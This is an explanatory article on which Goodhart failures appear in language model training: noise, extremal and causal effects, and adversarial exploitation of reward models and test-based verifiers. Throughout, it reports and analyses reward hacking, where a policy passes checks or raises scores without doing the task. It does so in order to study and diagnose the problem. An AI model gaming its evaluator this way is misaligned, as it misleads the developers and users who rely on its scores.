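# Which kind of Goodhart failure does language model training show? The evidence on statistical error and evaluator exploitation

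## What is Goodhart's law, and where do proxies enter language model training?

Goodhart's law is the observation that a measure tends to become a less useful guide once people act on it. It is named after the British economist Charles Goodhart, who argued in a 1975 article on monetary policy that statistical patterns tend to break down when an authority relies on them to control the economy. The better-known version is shorter: a measure stops being a good one as soon as it becomes a target. The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern popularized it in *‘Improving ratings’* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities.

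Goodhart's law applies to machine learning because training maximizes a number that is rarely the thing developers want. Developers want a language model to produce things such as accurate answers, sound advice and working code. They can't measure these goals directly, so they train the model on a substitute, or proxy. Optimizing the proxy can make it diverge from the goal through several different mechanisms.

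### Four ways for a proxy to fail

In *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, Manheim and Garrabrant (2018) say a Goodhart effect occurs when optimization causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. They distinguish four variants: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial. MIRI's *New paper* (2018), Garrabrant's short announcement of the taxonomy for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a research nonprofit, uses examples from basketball. In these examples, a coach wants good players but cannot watch anyone play, so the coach chooses them by height.

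Regressional Goodhart is the mildest case. Height helps in basketball, so a coach who picks tall people gets a better team than one who picks at random. But ability also depends on many other things, and a random seven-footer in his twenties would probably lose to the best player in the game, whom Garrabrant puts at only 6'3". Selecting on a noisy proxy selects the noise along with the goal, so the gain is real but smaller than the coach would expect from the proxy. Manheim and Garrabrant call this effect unavoidable, since any inexact measure produces it. Demski and Garrabrant (2019) point out in *Embedded Agency* that someone who knows how noisy the measure is can discount for it in advance, although the discount often doesn't improve the choice itself.

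Extremal Goodhart occurs when the coach looks for the tallest person anywhere. The tallest on record, Robert Wadlow, stood 8'11" (2.72 m) because of a pituitary disorder, wore leg braces and had little feeling in his legs and feet. The link between height and ability holds among people of ordinary height but fails far outside that range, because a different process produces the extreme values. Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways this can happen. In the first, the proxy was always a simplification, such as a straight line fitted to part of a curve, and the error was too small to notice until optimization moved along the curve. In the second, the relationship itself changes past a boundary, as when wind exceeds an anemometer's design limit and the readings come out too low.

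To illustrate causal Goodhart, suppose the coach gives the players shoes with very thick soles instead of selecting tall players. Their measured height goes up, but they play no better, because the height added by shoes isn't what makes tall players good. (In Garrabrant's own example, height is the goal and playing basketball is the proxy. A person who wants to grow notices that basketball players are tall and takes up the sport.) Causal Goodhart requires an intervention that raises the proxy without advancing the goal, whereas the first two variants require only selection among things that already exist.

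Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party, such as aspiring players who learn that a coach picks by height and lie about theirs. Manheim and Garrabrant connect this to Campbell's law, which says that the more a social indicator is used to make decisions, the more likely it is to be corrupted. They also discuss the "cobra effect", named after a possibly apocryphal story from colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. This story fits machine learning better than the height example because the authorities created the incentive that undermined their policy, much as a developer does by attaching reward to a score.

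The boundaries between these variants are not sharp. Manheim and Garrabrant say that the variants often occur together, and on their account an adversary works through the same mechanisms as the others, by making noise worse, steering into extreme regions or intervening on the measure. The forum post *Some Comments on “Goodhart Taxonomy”* doubts that the categories are exclusive and exhaustive, and argues that the regressional variant is not really Goodhart's law, though its author also came to think the scheme may be the best one can realistically get. The adversarial variant is defined by what an agent does, while the others are defined by noise, range or causal structure in the relationship between variables. A single episode can therefore fit two labels, which is a problem when the agent is a neural network, because nobody can simply look up its reasons.

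### From human preferences to a score

A language model begins as a network that predicts the next word or word fragment in a very large body of text, and at that stage it does little more than continue text. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) gives the example of the raw version of Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta. Given the opening words of a sentence about who was US president in 2006, it gives the right name and then continues with fragments of unrelated web text. Post-training, which is everything developers do after this first stage, turns the network into an assistant and introduces the proxies.

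The classic recipe dates from OpenAI's InstructGPT of 2022, and Lambert describes it in three steps. Developers first fine-tune the language model on example questions and answers, so that it responds to a request instead of continuing it. Next, they show people two responses to the same prompt and ask them to mark the better one. They use these comparisons to train a reward model, usually a copy of the fine-tuned language model with an added output that returns a single number, so that preferred responses tend to get higher numbers than rejected ones. InstructGPT used about 33,000 prompts for this step. Finally, the language model responds to a set of prompts (about 31,000 for InstructGPT), the reward model scores the responses, and reinforcement learning makes high-scoring responses more likely.

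The *policy* is the language model being optimized, treated as a probability distribution over possible responses to a prompt. The *proxy reward* is the score that training or selection optimizes. The *evaluator* is whatever produces that score, such as a reward model, a human rater, a test suite or another language model acting as judge.

Best-of-n sampling is another way to optimize for a proxy, besides reinforcement learning. The policy produces n responses to a prompt, and the system keeps the one with the highest proxy reward. The network doesn't change, so best-of-n can only pick from what the starting policy already produces. Reinforcement learning changes the policy at each step, so the policy can end up much further from where it started.

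Researchers measure that distance by *KL divergence*. For each response sampled from the optimized policy, they divide its probability under that policy by its probability under the starting policy, then average the logarithm of this ratio over the responses. The result is zero when the two policies are identical. With natural logarithms the unit is the nat, and 6 nats means, roughly, that the optimized policy's typical response has become 400 times as probable as it was. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, study divergences of about this size. Picking the best of 1,000 responses amounts to about 6 nats, and picking the best of 60,000 to about 10. They also found that reinforcement learning produces far more KL divergence than best-of-n for the same improvement, so KL divergence is better for comparing runs of one method than for comparing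 different methods. Most training of this kind subtracts a penalty for KL divergence from the reward to keep the policy close to where it started.

Developers constrain the policy to limit *overoptimization*, in which more proxy reward, past some point, brings less of what they wanted. Lambert distinguishes this from overfitting, where a model memorizes its training examples and does worse on new ones by the same measure. In overoptimization, the policy gets better at earning the score even on new prompts, but the score is an imperfect measure of what the developers wanted.

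Detecting overoptimization requires a second measure, the *gold reward*, that the language model is not trained to maximize. Collecting enough human judgments for such experiments would cost too much, so Gao and colleagues had a reward model with 6 billion parameters label pairs of responses in place of people, then trained smaller proxy reward models on the labels. This design makes the gap between proxy and gold easy to measure, but it treats the gold model's scores as the truth. Real products have a second gap, between what raters mark as better and what users need, which Gao and colleagues note their set-up does not capture. For example, if raters prefer flattering answers, a reward model trained on their judgments may faithfully reproduce that preference.

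### Tests and answer keys

Since late 2024, a growing share of post-training has used a different kind of evaluator, called a *verifier*. A verifier is a program that checks a model's answers, which is possible for many tasks in mathematics and programming because there is something to check them against. Lambert and his colleagues coined the name "reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards" for training on a verifier's output.

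The Chinese company DeepSeek gave one of the clearest public descriptions of the method in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics problems, the model had to put its final answer in a set place, such as a box, so that a simple rule could compare it with the known solution. For programming problems, DeepSeek checked the code with a compiler and prepared test cases. It also added a reward for correct formatting and gave it the same weight as the reward for correct answers. DeepSeek placed no constraint on the content of the reasoning when it trained DeepSeek-R1-Zero, the version built by reinforcement learning alone.

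DeepSeek chose rules over reward models here because it had seen reward models lead to reward hacking in large-scale training. *Reward hacking* means earning high proxy reward while failing the intended task, whatever the cause. DeepSeek still used reward models for general requests, which have no answer key. The final reinforcement learning stage of DeepSeek-R1 used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of its 1,700 steps, because longer exposure could cause reward hacking. DeepSeek also balanced the lengths of preferred and rejected responses in its preference data, so that the reward model would not learn to score answers higher just for being long.

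The company's earlier *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) went further and called rule-based checking "resistant to manipulation or exploitation". That is reasonable in comparison with a neural network's prediction of human preferences, but the check is still a proxy for the goal. Test cases cover only some of the inputs a program will receive, and a worthless derivation can end in the correct answer. A verifier has less noise and fewer soft biases than a reward model, but a policy that finds a way to pass the check without doing the task still receives full reward. The evidence from coding and reasoning tasks bears directly on how often that happens.

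### Why the question has more than two answers

Much of what goes wrong in training may have causes other than the two that public discussion tends to offer for models that score well and behave badly. The first is that the measure was noisy and training picked up some of the noise, and the second is that the model gamed the measure. According to Demski and Garrabrant, people who cite Goodhart's law usually have the second, adversarial explanation in mind.

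Gao and colleagues use answer length to illustrate two different failures. In the first, extremal Goodhart, longer answers were better throughout the reward model's training data, and the reward model learned the rule "longer is better". Optimization then produces answers longer than any in the data, where the rule no longer holds. In the second, causal Goodhart, informative answers happen to be long, but only their informativeness makes them better. A policy that pads its answers then raises the score without improving quality at any length. (Gao and colleagues use the causal label somewhat more loosely than Manheim and Garrabrant, and treat it as a generalization of the regressional variant.) Either way, the user gets a bloated answer. The error is systematic, not just noise, and it can occur even if the model doesn't represent its evaluator in any way.

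Some cases are harder to classify as extremal or adversarial. Lambert mentions policies that repeat rare word fragments because a quirk in the reward model happens to score them highly. This looks like an exploit from outside, but reinforcement learning strengthens whatever scored well, so a policy can arrive at such a quirk by trial and error, without any insight into the reward model. The adversarial label, in the sense that worries people, fits better when the policy's behavior depends on information about the evaluator, that is, when it finds out how the check works and acts on the weakness. "Reward hacking" covers both cases, so a count of reward hacks doesn't show how many are of each kind.

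Demski and Garrabrant suggest that the variants tend to appear at successively higher levels of optimization power, in the order regressional, causal, extremal, adversarial. They warn that success with the early variants does not mean success with all of them. This ordering is a theoretical conjecture with no measurements to support it. If it is roughly right, the same training method could produce what looks like noise in a weak model under light optimization pressure and what looks like a different kind of failure in a stronger model. Gao and colleagues expected no adversarial effects in their own experiments because they judged their models not capable enough, and they cautioned that the regularities they found might break down in models that were.

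The kind of failure matters because developers can forecast failures that grow smoothly with optimization by measuring them in small experiments and extrapolating to the large run. Failures that depend on what the model can do may appear only in the large run.

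## What would each kind of failure look like in the data?

Experiments on this subject usually record a proxy score, a gold score and some measure of how hard the researchers optimized the policy. Each variant of Goodhart's law makes predictions about how these quantities move together, but the predictions overlap, so a single curve often fits more than one variant. Telling the variants apart usually takes an extra experiment.

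### Noise shrinks the gain

The regressional case has an exact formula. Suppose the proxy score of a response is X + Z, where X is its gold reward and Z is an error unrelated to X. Suppose also that both follow Gaussian (bell-curve) distributions centred on zero. Gao and colleagues prove that the gold reward to expect from a response with a given proxy score is then:

expected gold = proxy × Var(X) / (Var(X) + Var(Z))

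Var stands for variance, a measure of how widely a quantity is spread. If the two variances are equal, then on average half of a high score is luck, and a response with a proxy score of 3 has an expected gold reward of 1.5. If the variance of the error is a quarter of the variance of the gold reward, the fraction is 1/1.25, or 0.8, and the same response has an expected gold reward of 2.4. Averaging four independent ratings can turn the first case into the second, because the average has a quarter of the error variance of a single rating.

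The fraction doesn't depend on the score, so gold reward rises in proportion to proxy reward. If both variances are 1, the best of 100 responses has an average proxy score of about 3.5 and an average gold reward of about 1.8. For the best of 1,000, the figures are 4.6 and 2.3. The gap between proxy and gold has grown, so a developer who trusted the proxy would be more disappointed, but the response is still better. Under these assumptions noise never makes gold reward fall, so even a smooth decline is not a sign of regressional Goodhart. Gao and colleagues conclude that a fall means either that the noise violates the assumptions or that another kind of Goodhart effect is present.

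A weakening correlation is not a sign of harm either. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption that the error is unrelated to the goal. They show that if both are Gaussian and the goal varies more than the error, gold reward still rises without limit as the proxy does. But among responses whose proxy score passes a cutoff, the correlation between proxy and gold reward goes to zero as the cutoff rises. In the example where goal and error are independent and each has a variance of 1, the correlation is 0.71 across all responses but about 0.31 among those with a proxy score above 3, because their proxy scores are all similar and noise accounts for much of the remaining difference between them. Majka and El-Mhamdi call this "benign" Goodhart. It fits Manheim and Garrabrant's definition of a Goodhart effect, a collapse in the statistical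 relationship, although optimization still raises gold reward.

Even with Gaussian variables, gold reward can fall as the proxy rises if the error varies more than the goal and the evaluator strongly overrates bad responses. But it then falls from the start, because jointly Gaussian variables have a linear relationship. A rise followed by a fall requires something else, such as heavy-tailed error, where huge errors are much more common than in a Gaussian distribution.

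### A turn without an adversary

Extremal Goodhart shows up as a gold reward that rises and then falls. Gao and colleagues attribute this reversal mainly to reward models scoring responses unlike any in their training data. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) gives a geometric explanation that doesn't require the evaluator to get worse.

"Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning" describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation, with later actions counting for less. Each policy is then a point, and the possible policies together fill a polytope, a convex shape with flat faces. A reward function is a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction earn more. Training on the proxy moves the point in the proxy's direction. If the angle between the proxy and the true reward is below 90 degrees, this raises both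 at first. Eventually the point reaches a face and can't continue straight. It then moves along the face in whatever direction still increases the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

Suppose a short answer has room for x units of correct content and y units of reassurance, with x + y at most 1. The proxy is x + 2y and the gold reward is 2x − 0.5y, so the proxy gives far too much weight to reassurance. Starting from an empty answer, the steepest way to raise the proxy is to add reassurance twice as fast as content, which also raises the gold reward. The answer is full when x is 1/3 and y is 2/3, with a proxy of 1.67 and a gold reward of 0.33. After that, the only way to raise the proxy is to replace content with reassurance. When the answer is all reassurance, the proxy is 2 and the gold reward is −0.5.

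The evaluator's bias in this example stays the same throughout, but it does no visible damage until the answer runs out of room. Gao and colleagues give a different explanation, but both produce the same rise and fall. New human comparisons of the optimized policy's responses could help separate the two explanations by showing whether the reward model now misjudges kinds of pairs that it used to judge correctly.

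Karwowski and colleagues checked how common the turn is by training on imperfect proxies in small simulated worlds, such as grids of up to 14 by 14 squares. They blended random pairs of reward functions to get proxies at various distances from the true reward. The turn, a rise in gold reward followed by a fall, occurred in 19.3% of the experiments, which yielded 30,400 data points. Falls were less likely when the angle between proxy and true reward was small. The percentage is a poor guide to how common the turn is in language models, whose rewards are not random and whose space of policies is vastly larger. But because the turn appeared even in worlds where a policy is just a table of probabilities, seeing it in a language model is weak evidence that the model is doing anything clever.

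Best-of-n sampling illustrates the same point without changing the policy. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) describes four possible courses for gold reward as n grows. It can rise throughout, fall throughout, rise and then fall, or fall and then rise. The paper explains the rise and fall as a winner's curse, named after auctions in which the highest bidder tends to be the one who most overestimated the item's value. But a winner's curse alone is regressional, and in the Gaussian case it only shrinks the gain. Gold reward falls only if the responses with the highest proxy scores are worse than those a little further down. The paper also concludes that the curve has at most one turning point. This holds if gold reward changes direction at most once as the proxy score increases, but several dips can produce several turns.

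### Features that only correlate with quality

Causal Goodhart is hard to identify from a curve. Gao and colleagues expected it to look like regressional Goodhart in their experiments. Optimizing a useless feature raises the proxy reward without changing the gold reward, so the total gain in gold reward is again a fraction of the gain in proxy reward. In Manheim and Garrabrant's example, a teacher drills students in general test-taking skills. Scores on two tests rise and the correlation between them probably weakens, but the students aren't necessarily worse off.

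Better measurement of the same kind doesn't fix this. If every rater prefers long answers, averaging four ratings reduces random error but keeps the preference for length. A direct test is to change the feature by hand, for example by padding answers without adding information, and score the answers again. If the proxy rises and gold reward doesn't, the evaluator is rewarding length itself. Repeating the test at ordinary and extreme lengths would distinguish causal failure from extremal failure.

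### What counts as adversarial?

Researchers disagree about whether adversarial Goodhart requires a goal or a model of the evaluator. Manheim and Garrabrant define it as requiring an agent whose goals differ from those of whoever set the measure. A language model may have no relevant goal before training, in which case the reward is the only incentive. Gao and colleagues describe a policy that "actively manipulates the proxy", and they link this more to ability than to goals.

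Other definitions don't depend on the policy's inner workings. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, requires only a systematic shift of probability toward outputs with high proxy reward and worse true reward, which can happen even if the policy has no goal and no idea of how the evaluator works. *A Vocabulary for Multi-Agent Automated Research Systems* (2026) describes Manheim and Garrabrant's taxonomy as separating benign drift from "optimization that seeks the gap", but treats the gap as a property of the proxy, whatever the optimizer intends.

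Much of this disagreement goes away if we distinguish exploiting a weakness from representing it. A policy *exploits a weakness* when a flaw that someone could name and fix makes some of its failed outputs score like successes, and it produces those outputs more often because the flaw is there. A policy *represents the weakness* when it also holds information about the flaw and uses that information in deciding what to produce. From here on, "adversarial" means that a policy exploits a weakness, and any claim that it also represents the weakness needs separate evidence. *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation* (Beigi, Jin and Huang, 2026) makes a similar distinction. It identifies hacks by proxy and gold scores alone, and uses other methods to measure what the model can work out about its evaluator.

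Under this usage, a policy that finds a flaw through trial and error counts as adversarial, even though Manheim and Garrabrant require a separate goal. The advantage is that researchers can tell from behavior whether a case qualifies. This usage also excludes mild biases. Padding, for example, usually earns a poor answer a few extra points without making it score like a good one, so it counts as causal or extremal unless the bias is extreme.

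### Signs of exploitation

If a policy exploits a specific flaw, its high-scoring failures should resemble one another because they use the same trick, whereas a general loss of accuracy would produce many kinds of failure. Hack rates should also rise with ability, because a weak model can't find and carry out a trick that takes several correct steps. This should hold at least until models are good enough that doing the task as intended takes less effort than exploiting the flaw.

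Ordinary mistakes that slip past a test, by contrast, tend to become less common as models become more capable. In *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024) drew at least 200 programs per task from most of their models on HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. They then ran the programs that passed the original tests on a much larger set of hidden tests, which served as the gold measure. Weaker models had more programs that passed the original tests but failed the hidden ones, and the relationship was nearly linear across several model families. Nothing in the set-up gave the models a reason to aim at the limits of the tests, although the paper describes these fragile programs as exploiting them. Weaker models make more errors, and thin tests miss some of them. Whether such failures become more or less common as ability rises therefore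 helps distinguish ordinary errors from exploitation of the test.

A more direct test is to patch the suspected flaw and train again. If the policy had been exploiting that flaw, the failures should disappear or move to a different flaw. Patching needs a control, though, as an experiment outside language modeling illustrates. *How Hackable Is Your Speech Quality Metric?* (2026) studies a system that cleans up speech recordings and is rewarded according to a neural network's prediction of sound quality. Training raised the predicted quality by 0.26 but lowered PESQ, an established measure of speech quality, by 0.23. With a patched predictor, the predicted quality rose just as much, but PESQ fell by only 0.03.

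A control predictor, patched with random pairs of examples, did equally well, with PESQ up by 0.02. Patching may therefore have made the predictor more robust in general rather than closing a particular loophole. In that case, we can't use the improvement to identify the flaw that the system had been using. The original drop in PESQ was also uncertain, at plus or minus 0.17, and a measure of signal distortion worsened by about 6 decibels in all three versions.

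Retraining the evaluator on fresh judgments is a broader form of patching. Gao and colleagues predicted its effect from their fitted curves, assuming the coefficients stay the same from round to round. Fresh reward models should recover some of the gold reward that the policy loses as the gold-reward curve turns down, and the amount recovered should grow with the logarithm of the number of rounds. The regressional shortfall should remain. A loss that survives retraining therefore suggests noise or a bias that the new judgments share. If the loss disappears, it could be extremal or adversarial, and a developer would then have to check whether an equally specific new failure replaces it.

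The policy's written reasoning can be evidence that it represents the flaw, for instance if it writes that a test checks only three inputs and then handles only those three. The absence of such reasoning is only weak evidence that it doesn't, because a policy can use information that it doesn't write down. A stronger test is to change what the prompt reveals about the evaluator while keeping the task the same. If the failures change to match the description, the policy is using it.

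### How averages hide exploits

Researchers usually plot gold reward averaged over many prompts, and averaging can turn a series of separate exploits into a smooth curve. Suppose each response has a probability of 0.001 of hitting a loophole that earns the top score. Best-of-n picks an exploit whenever at least one of the n responses contains it, so the hack rate is 1 − (1 − 0.001)ⁿ. This rises smoothly from 9.5% at n = 100 to 63% at n = 1,000.

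If the honest responses follow the Gaussian example with both variances equal to 1, and an exploit has a gold reward of zero, average gold reward is about 1.1 at n = 10, 1.6 at n = 100 and 0.8 at n = 1,000. The curve rises and falls as it would under extremal Goodhart, although the model contains only harmless noise and one loophole. But few of the responses selected at n = 1,000 have a gold reward near the 0.8 average, because 63% have a gold reward of zero and the others average 2.3. A histogram of gold rewards would show a spike at zero, whereas gradual drift would move the whole distribution down.

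A policy that is ten times more likely to find the loophole reaches a hack rate of 63% at n = 100. KL divergence, the usual measure of optimization, doesn't reflect this difference because for best-of-n it depends only on n. At n = 100 it is about 3.6 nats for both policies, although their hack rates are 9.5% and 63%. If researchers compare only the averaged curves, the more capable policy seems to have a less reliable evaluator.

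Real prompts differ in how easy their loopholes are to find, which makes the average even smoother. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) studied the same formula for models that make repeated attempts at a problem. On any one problem, the chance that every attempt fails shrinks exponentially with the number of attempts. The average of that chance over many problems can shrink much more slowly, following a power law, because a few problems with tiny chances of success dominate the average once models have solved the rest. They confirmed this with 128 mathematics problems and 159 harmful requests that people had used to get around models' safety training.

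They could also forecast the averaged curve from the distribution of single-attempt success rates. If loopholes behave the same way, a developer could predict quite accurately how the hack rate grows under best-of-n even when discrete exploits cause the growth, so smooth, predictable growth doesn't rule out the adversarial variant. The forecast would be less reliable under reinforcement learning, which makes an exploit more probable as soon as it earns reward.

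Looking at one prompt at a time helps, but a single run can also mislead. Gao and colleagues print the selected answers to the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" The best of 10 answers was a sponge, with a gold score of 0.48. The best of 100 was about a tornado and scored −0.34, and the best of 30,000 was about a pothole and scored 0.55. The proxy score never fell. These swings in the gold score don't reveal an exploit, because the answers in one batch depend on chance. Researchers need many batches per prompt to see whether answers using the same trick keep getting selected.

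The way researchers score failures can also create or remove a turn. Stroebl and colleagues let models keep trying until a program passed the original tests, then scored the same programs with different penalties for an incorrect program that passed. Extra attempts could only help when there was no penalty, but with a realistic one, the best number of attempts was often below 10. The problems that take many attempts are the hard ones, and on those the first program to pass is more likely to be wrong.

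The table lists the pattern each variant would produce in the data, the other explanations that could account for it, and the tests that would distinguish between them. Adversarial Goodhart has two rows because showing that a model exploits a flaw requires different evidence from showing that it represents the flaw.

| Variant | Signature | Rival explanations | Test that separates them |
|---|---|---|---|
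| Regressional | Gold rises by a steady fraction of the gain in proxy and doesn't fall | A shared bias toward a useless feature | Average more independent ratings: a shortfall due to noise shrinks, one due to shared bias stays |
| Causal | Proxy rises with a feature that leaves gold unchanged | Random noise; a feature that helps only up to a point | Edit that feature alone, at ordinary and extreme levels |
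| Extremal | Gold rises and then falls as outputs become unusual | A constant bias that bites at a limit; heavy-tailed error; rare exploits averaged together | Check the evaluator's accuracy on optimized outputs, and plot the spread of gold rewards as well as the mean |
| Adversarial: exploits a weakness | Failures share a trick, become more common in policies able to carry it out, and stop or move when the flaw closes | Honest mistakes that pass a thin test; an evaluator that improved in general | Close the flaw and compare with a control patch; compare models of different ability |
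| Adversarial: represents the weakness | Behavior follows information about the evaluator, sometimes with explicit reasoning about it | Trial and error during training | Change what the prompt reveals about the evaluator and keep the task the same |

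## What did the first reward-model overoptimization curves show?

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) measured overoptimization with human judges, before anyone had a formula for it. They trained language models to summarize Reddit posts, using a reward model that predicted which of two summaries people would prefer. They then optimized several policies against an early version of the reward model to different degrees and asked labelers to compare the results with human-written summaries. Light optimization improved the summaries. With more optimization, the labelers' ratings fell below the reward model's predictions, and eventually its scores became negatively correlated with their preferences.

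Each point on that curve required new human judgments, so there were too few points to show how the curve depends on the size of the models or the amount of data. To collect more points, Gao and colleagues used a gold reward model in place of the labelers.

### The experiment

All the models came from the GPT-3 family. The gold reward model was InstructGPT's 6-billion-parameter reward model, and the proxy reward models ranged from 3 million to 3 billion parameters. Gao and colleagues also trained two smaller proxies but dropped them because they were barely better than chance. Most runs used a policy with 1.2 billion parameters, and a few used one with 6 billion.

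To produce training data, the policy wrote two responses to the same prompt, and the one with the higher gold score was labeled as preferred. Gao and colleagues made 100,000 comparisons this way and held back 10% of them to test the proxies. Unlike human judgments, the labels contained no randomness, because the gold model always ranks a given pair the same way.

They then optimized the policy against each proxy, using either best-of-n or proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They set the starting policy's average score to zero and scaled the gold scores to have a standard deviation of 1, so a gold reward of 1 means one standard deviation above the starting policy's average.

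### Two formulas for gold reward

Gao and colleagues plotted gold reward against the square root of the KL divergence, which they called d. They took the square root because KL divergence behaves like a squared distance: doubling a small change to the policy roughly quadruples it. Two short formulas fit the averaged curves well:

best-of-n: R = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R = d(α − β log d)

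R is the gain in gold reward over the starting policy. The constants α and β differ between the two methods and depend on the reward model. Under best-of-n, α is the rate at which gold reward rises at first, and β determines how strongly the curve bends downward.

Gold reward peaks where the slope is zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so the peak is at d = α/2β, with a value of α²/4β, and gold reward returns to its starting level at twice that distance. For reinforcement learning, the slope is α − β − β log d, so the peak is at d = exp(α/β − 1). The decline is more gradual, since gold reward returns to its starting level only at about 2.7 times the peak distance.

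With illustrative values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, which are not from the experiment, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when d = 2.5. Reaching that peak takes about 1,400 responses per prompt.

| Responses (n) | KL divergence (nats) | d | Gold reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.4 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 2.43 | 1.25 |
| 1,400 | 6.2 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 3.16 | 1.16 |
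| 200 billion | 25.0 | 5.00 | 0.00 |

In this example, the best of 100 responses gets 94% of the available gain, and the gain falls slowly past the peak. Losing all of the gains from best-of-n would take 200 billion responses, which nobody will draw in practice. Reinforcement learning has no such built-in limit, because training can keep moving the policy.

The best stopping point is also harder to estimate for reinforcement learning, because it depends exponentially on the ratio α/β. With α = 1, reducing β from 0.4 to 0.3 moves the peak from a KL divergence of 20 nats to 106. The same 25% reduction moves the best-of-n peak in the table only from 6.2 nats to 11.

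The reinforcement learning formula can't be right for very small d, because its slope becomes infinite as d approaches zero. Gao and colleagues fixed this by replacing log d with log(1 + d), but that version extrapolated substantially worse. They also tried power laws, which need a third constant. The formula they kept summarizes the measurements well but has no theory behind it.

### The forecast from 1,000 to 60,000 responses

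For best-of-n, Gao and colleagues calculated the KL divergence from n alone, as log n − (n−1)/n. The formula comes from ranking all the policy's possible responses by proxy score, on a scale from 0 to 1 where a random response is equally likely to land anywhere. The best of n responses is n·uⁿ⁻¹ times as likely as a single response to land near rank u. KL divergence is the average logarithm of this ratio over best-of-n draws, or log n plus (n−1) times the average of log u. That average is −1/n, which gives the formula. When n is large, each tenfold increase in n adds about 2.3 nats.

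The derivation assumes that the policy almost never gives the same response twice. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the formula is in general only an upper bound. For example, if a model has two equally likely answers, the true divergence can't exceed 0.69 nats, however large n is. The formula may therefore overstate the divergence for prompts with short, obvious answers. This affects comparisons with reinforcement learning, but not predictions about best-of-n itself, where d is just another way of writing n.

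Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000. They then ran the experiment up to n = 60,000, and the formula predicted the new gold scores well. This is the paper's best evidence that the regularity is real, because they could not have adjusted the formula to fit results they had not seen. However, the test covers a fairly narrow range, since sampling sixty times as many responses raises d only from about 2.4 to 3.2.

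The formula for reinforcement learning had a weaker test. In the 2023 conference version of their paper, Gao and colleagues explain that they chose it after seeing all the data. They fitted its constants to the early part of each run and checked it against the rest, but the later data had already influenced their choice of formula.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" gives no satisfactory formula for the proxy reward. The proxy reward grew roughly in proportion to d, but it deviated enough that a straight line extrapolated badly.

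### What changed the curves

Larger reward models led to higher gold reward. With the policy and the amount of data fixed, α and β for best-of-n changed smoothly, roughly in line with the logarithm of the proxy's parameter count. For reinforcement learning, a single value of α worked for every size, and only β fell as the proxy grew. Under the formula, a lower β means that gold reward peaks later and higher. A developer could therefore use small proxies to estimate how much gold reward a larger one would deliver.

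More training data also helped, but only above about 2,000 comparisons. Below that, reward models of every size did little better than guessing. One pass through 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for pure guessing. Repeating the same comparisons helped much less than adding new ones. Four passes through the 2,000 comparisons gave a loss of 0.684, while one pass through 8,000 gave 0.655. The constants changed less regularly with data than with model size, so Gao and colleagues gave no formula for the effect of data.

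They also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would hold up equally well under optimization, even if one reached that loss through its size and the other through more training data. They found weak evidence for this.

Reinforcement learning and best-of-n look more similar when gold reward is plotted against proxy reward instead of KL divergence. Reinforcement learning starts with a larger gap between proxy and gold reward, but its gold reward reaches a higher peak.

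The KL penalty let the policy earn more proxy reward at a given KL divergence but did not change the gold reward at that divergence. For gold reward, adding the penalty was equivalent to stopping training early. In a forum thread that Leo Gao opened, a reader pointed out that the penalized and unpenalized policies must still differ, since they earn different proxy rewards at the same divergence. One of the authors had no good explanation, but guessed that a penalized run, which takes more steps to reach the same divergence, might use the extra steps to exploit the proxy further. The authors were less confident in the KL penalty result than in their other results because it depended on the training settings.

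Policy size had little effect on overoptimization. The 6-billion-parameter policy started from a higher gold reward than the smaller policy and gained less from optimization. But gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence for both policies, and the gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same. Gao and colleagues had expected the larger policy to overoptimize sooner. They repeated the comparison with a reward model of 3 billion parameters instead of 12 million and got similar results.

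### How Gao and colleagues explained the curves

The paper links the two constants to different variants of Goodhart's law. Proxy reward rises roughly in proportion to d, and Gao and colleagues interpret the difference between its slope and α as the amount of regressional Goodhart.

This is plausible given the Gaussian example in which goal and error vary equally. The average gold reward there was 1.8 for the best of 100 responses and 2.3 for the best of 1,000, or about 0.94 in both cases when divided by d. A perfect evaluator would give about 1.3. Noise therefore lowers the slope but leaves the line nearly straight. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) goes further and argues that picking among Gaussian draws should produce the whole √KL rise. If so, we can learn little about language models in particular from the rising part of the curve.

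Gao and colleagues expected extremal Goodhart to account for most of β. That would explain why larger reward models have a lower β, since they would generalize better to unfamiliar responses. This explanation is an interpretation of the trend, not a separate finding. The 2023 version of the paper keeps the discussion of regressional Goodhart but drops the passages that attribute β to extremal Goodhart and describe causal Goodhart.

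Causal Goodhart would look much like noise in these curves, but Stiennon and colleagues had checked directly for one likely case, a bias toward length. Labelers made small edits that improved summaries, and a reward model with 6.7 billion parameters scored the improved version higher 82.8% of the time, close to the 84.1% rate at which a separate group of people preferred it. When the edit made the summary shorter, the rates fell to 62.6% for the reward model and 76.4% for people.

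The paper assumes that adversarial Goodhart does not occur, because the models seemed too weak for it. But best-of-n can also select an exploit that the policy produces by chance.

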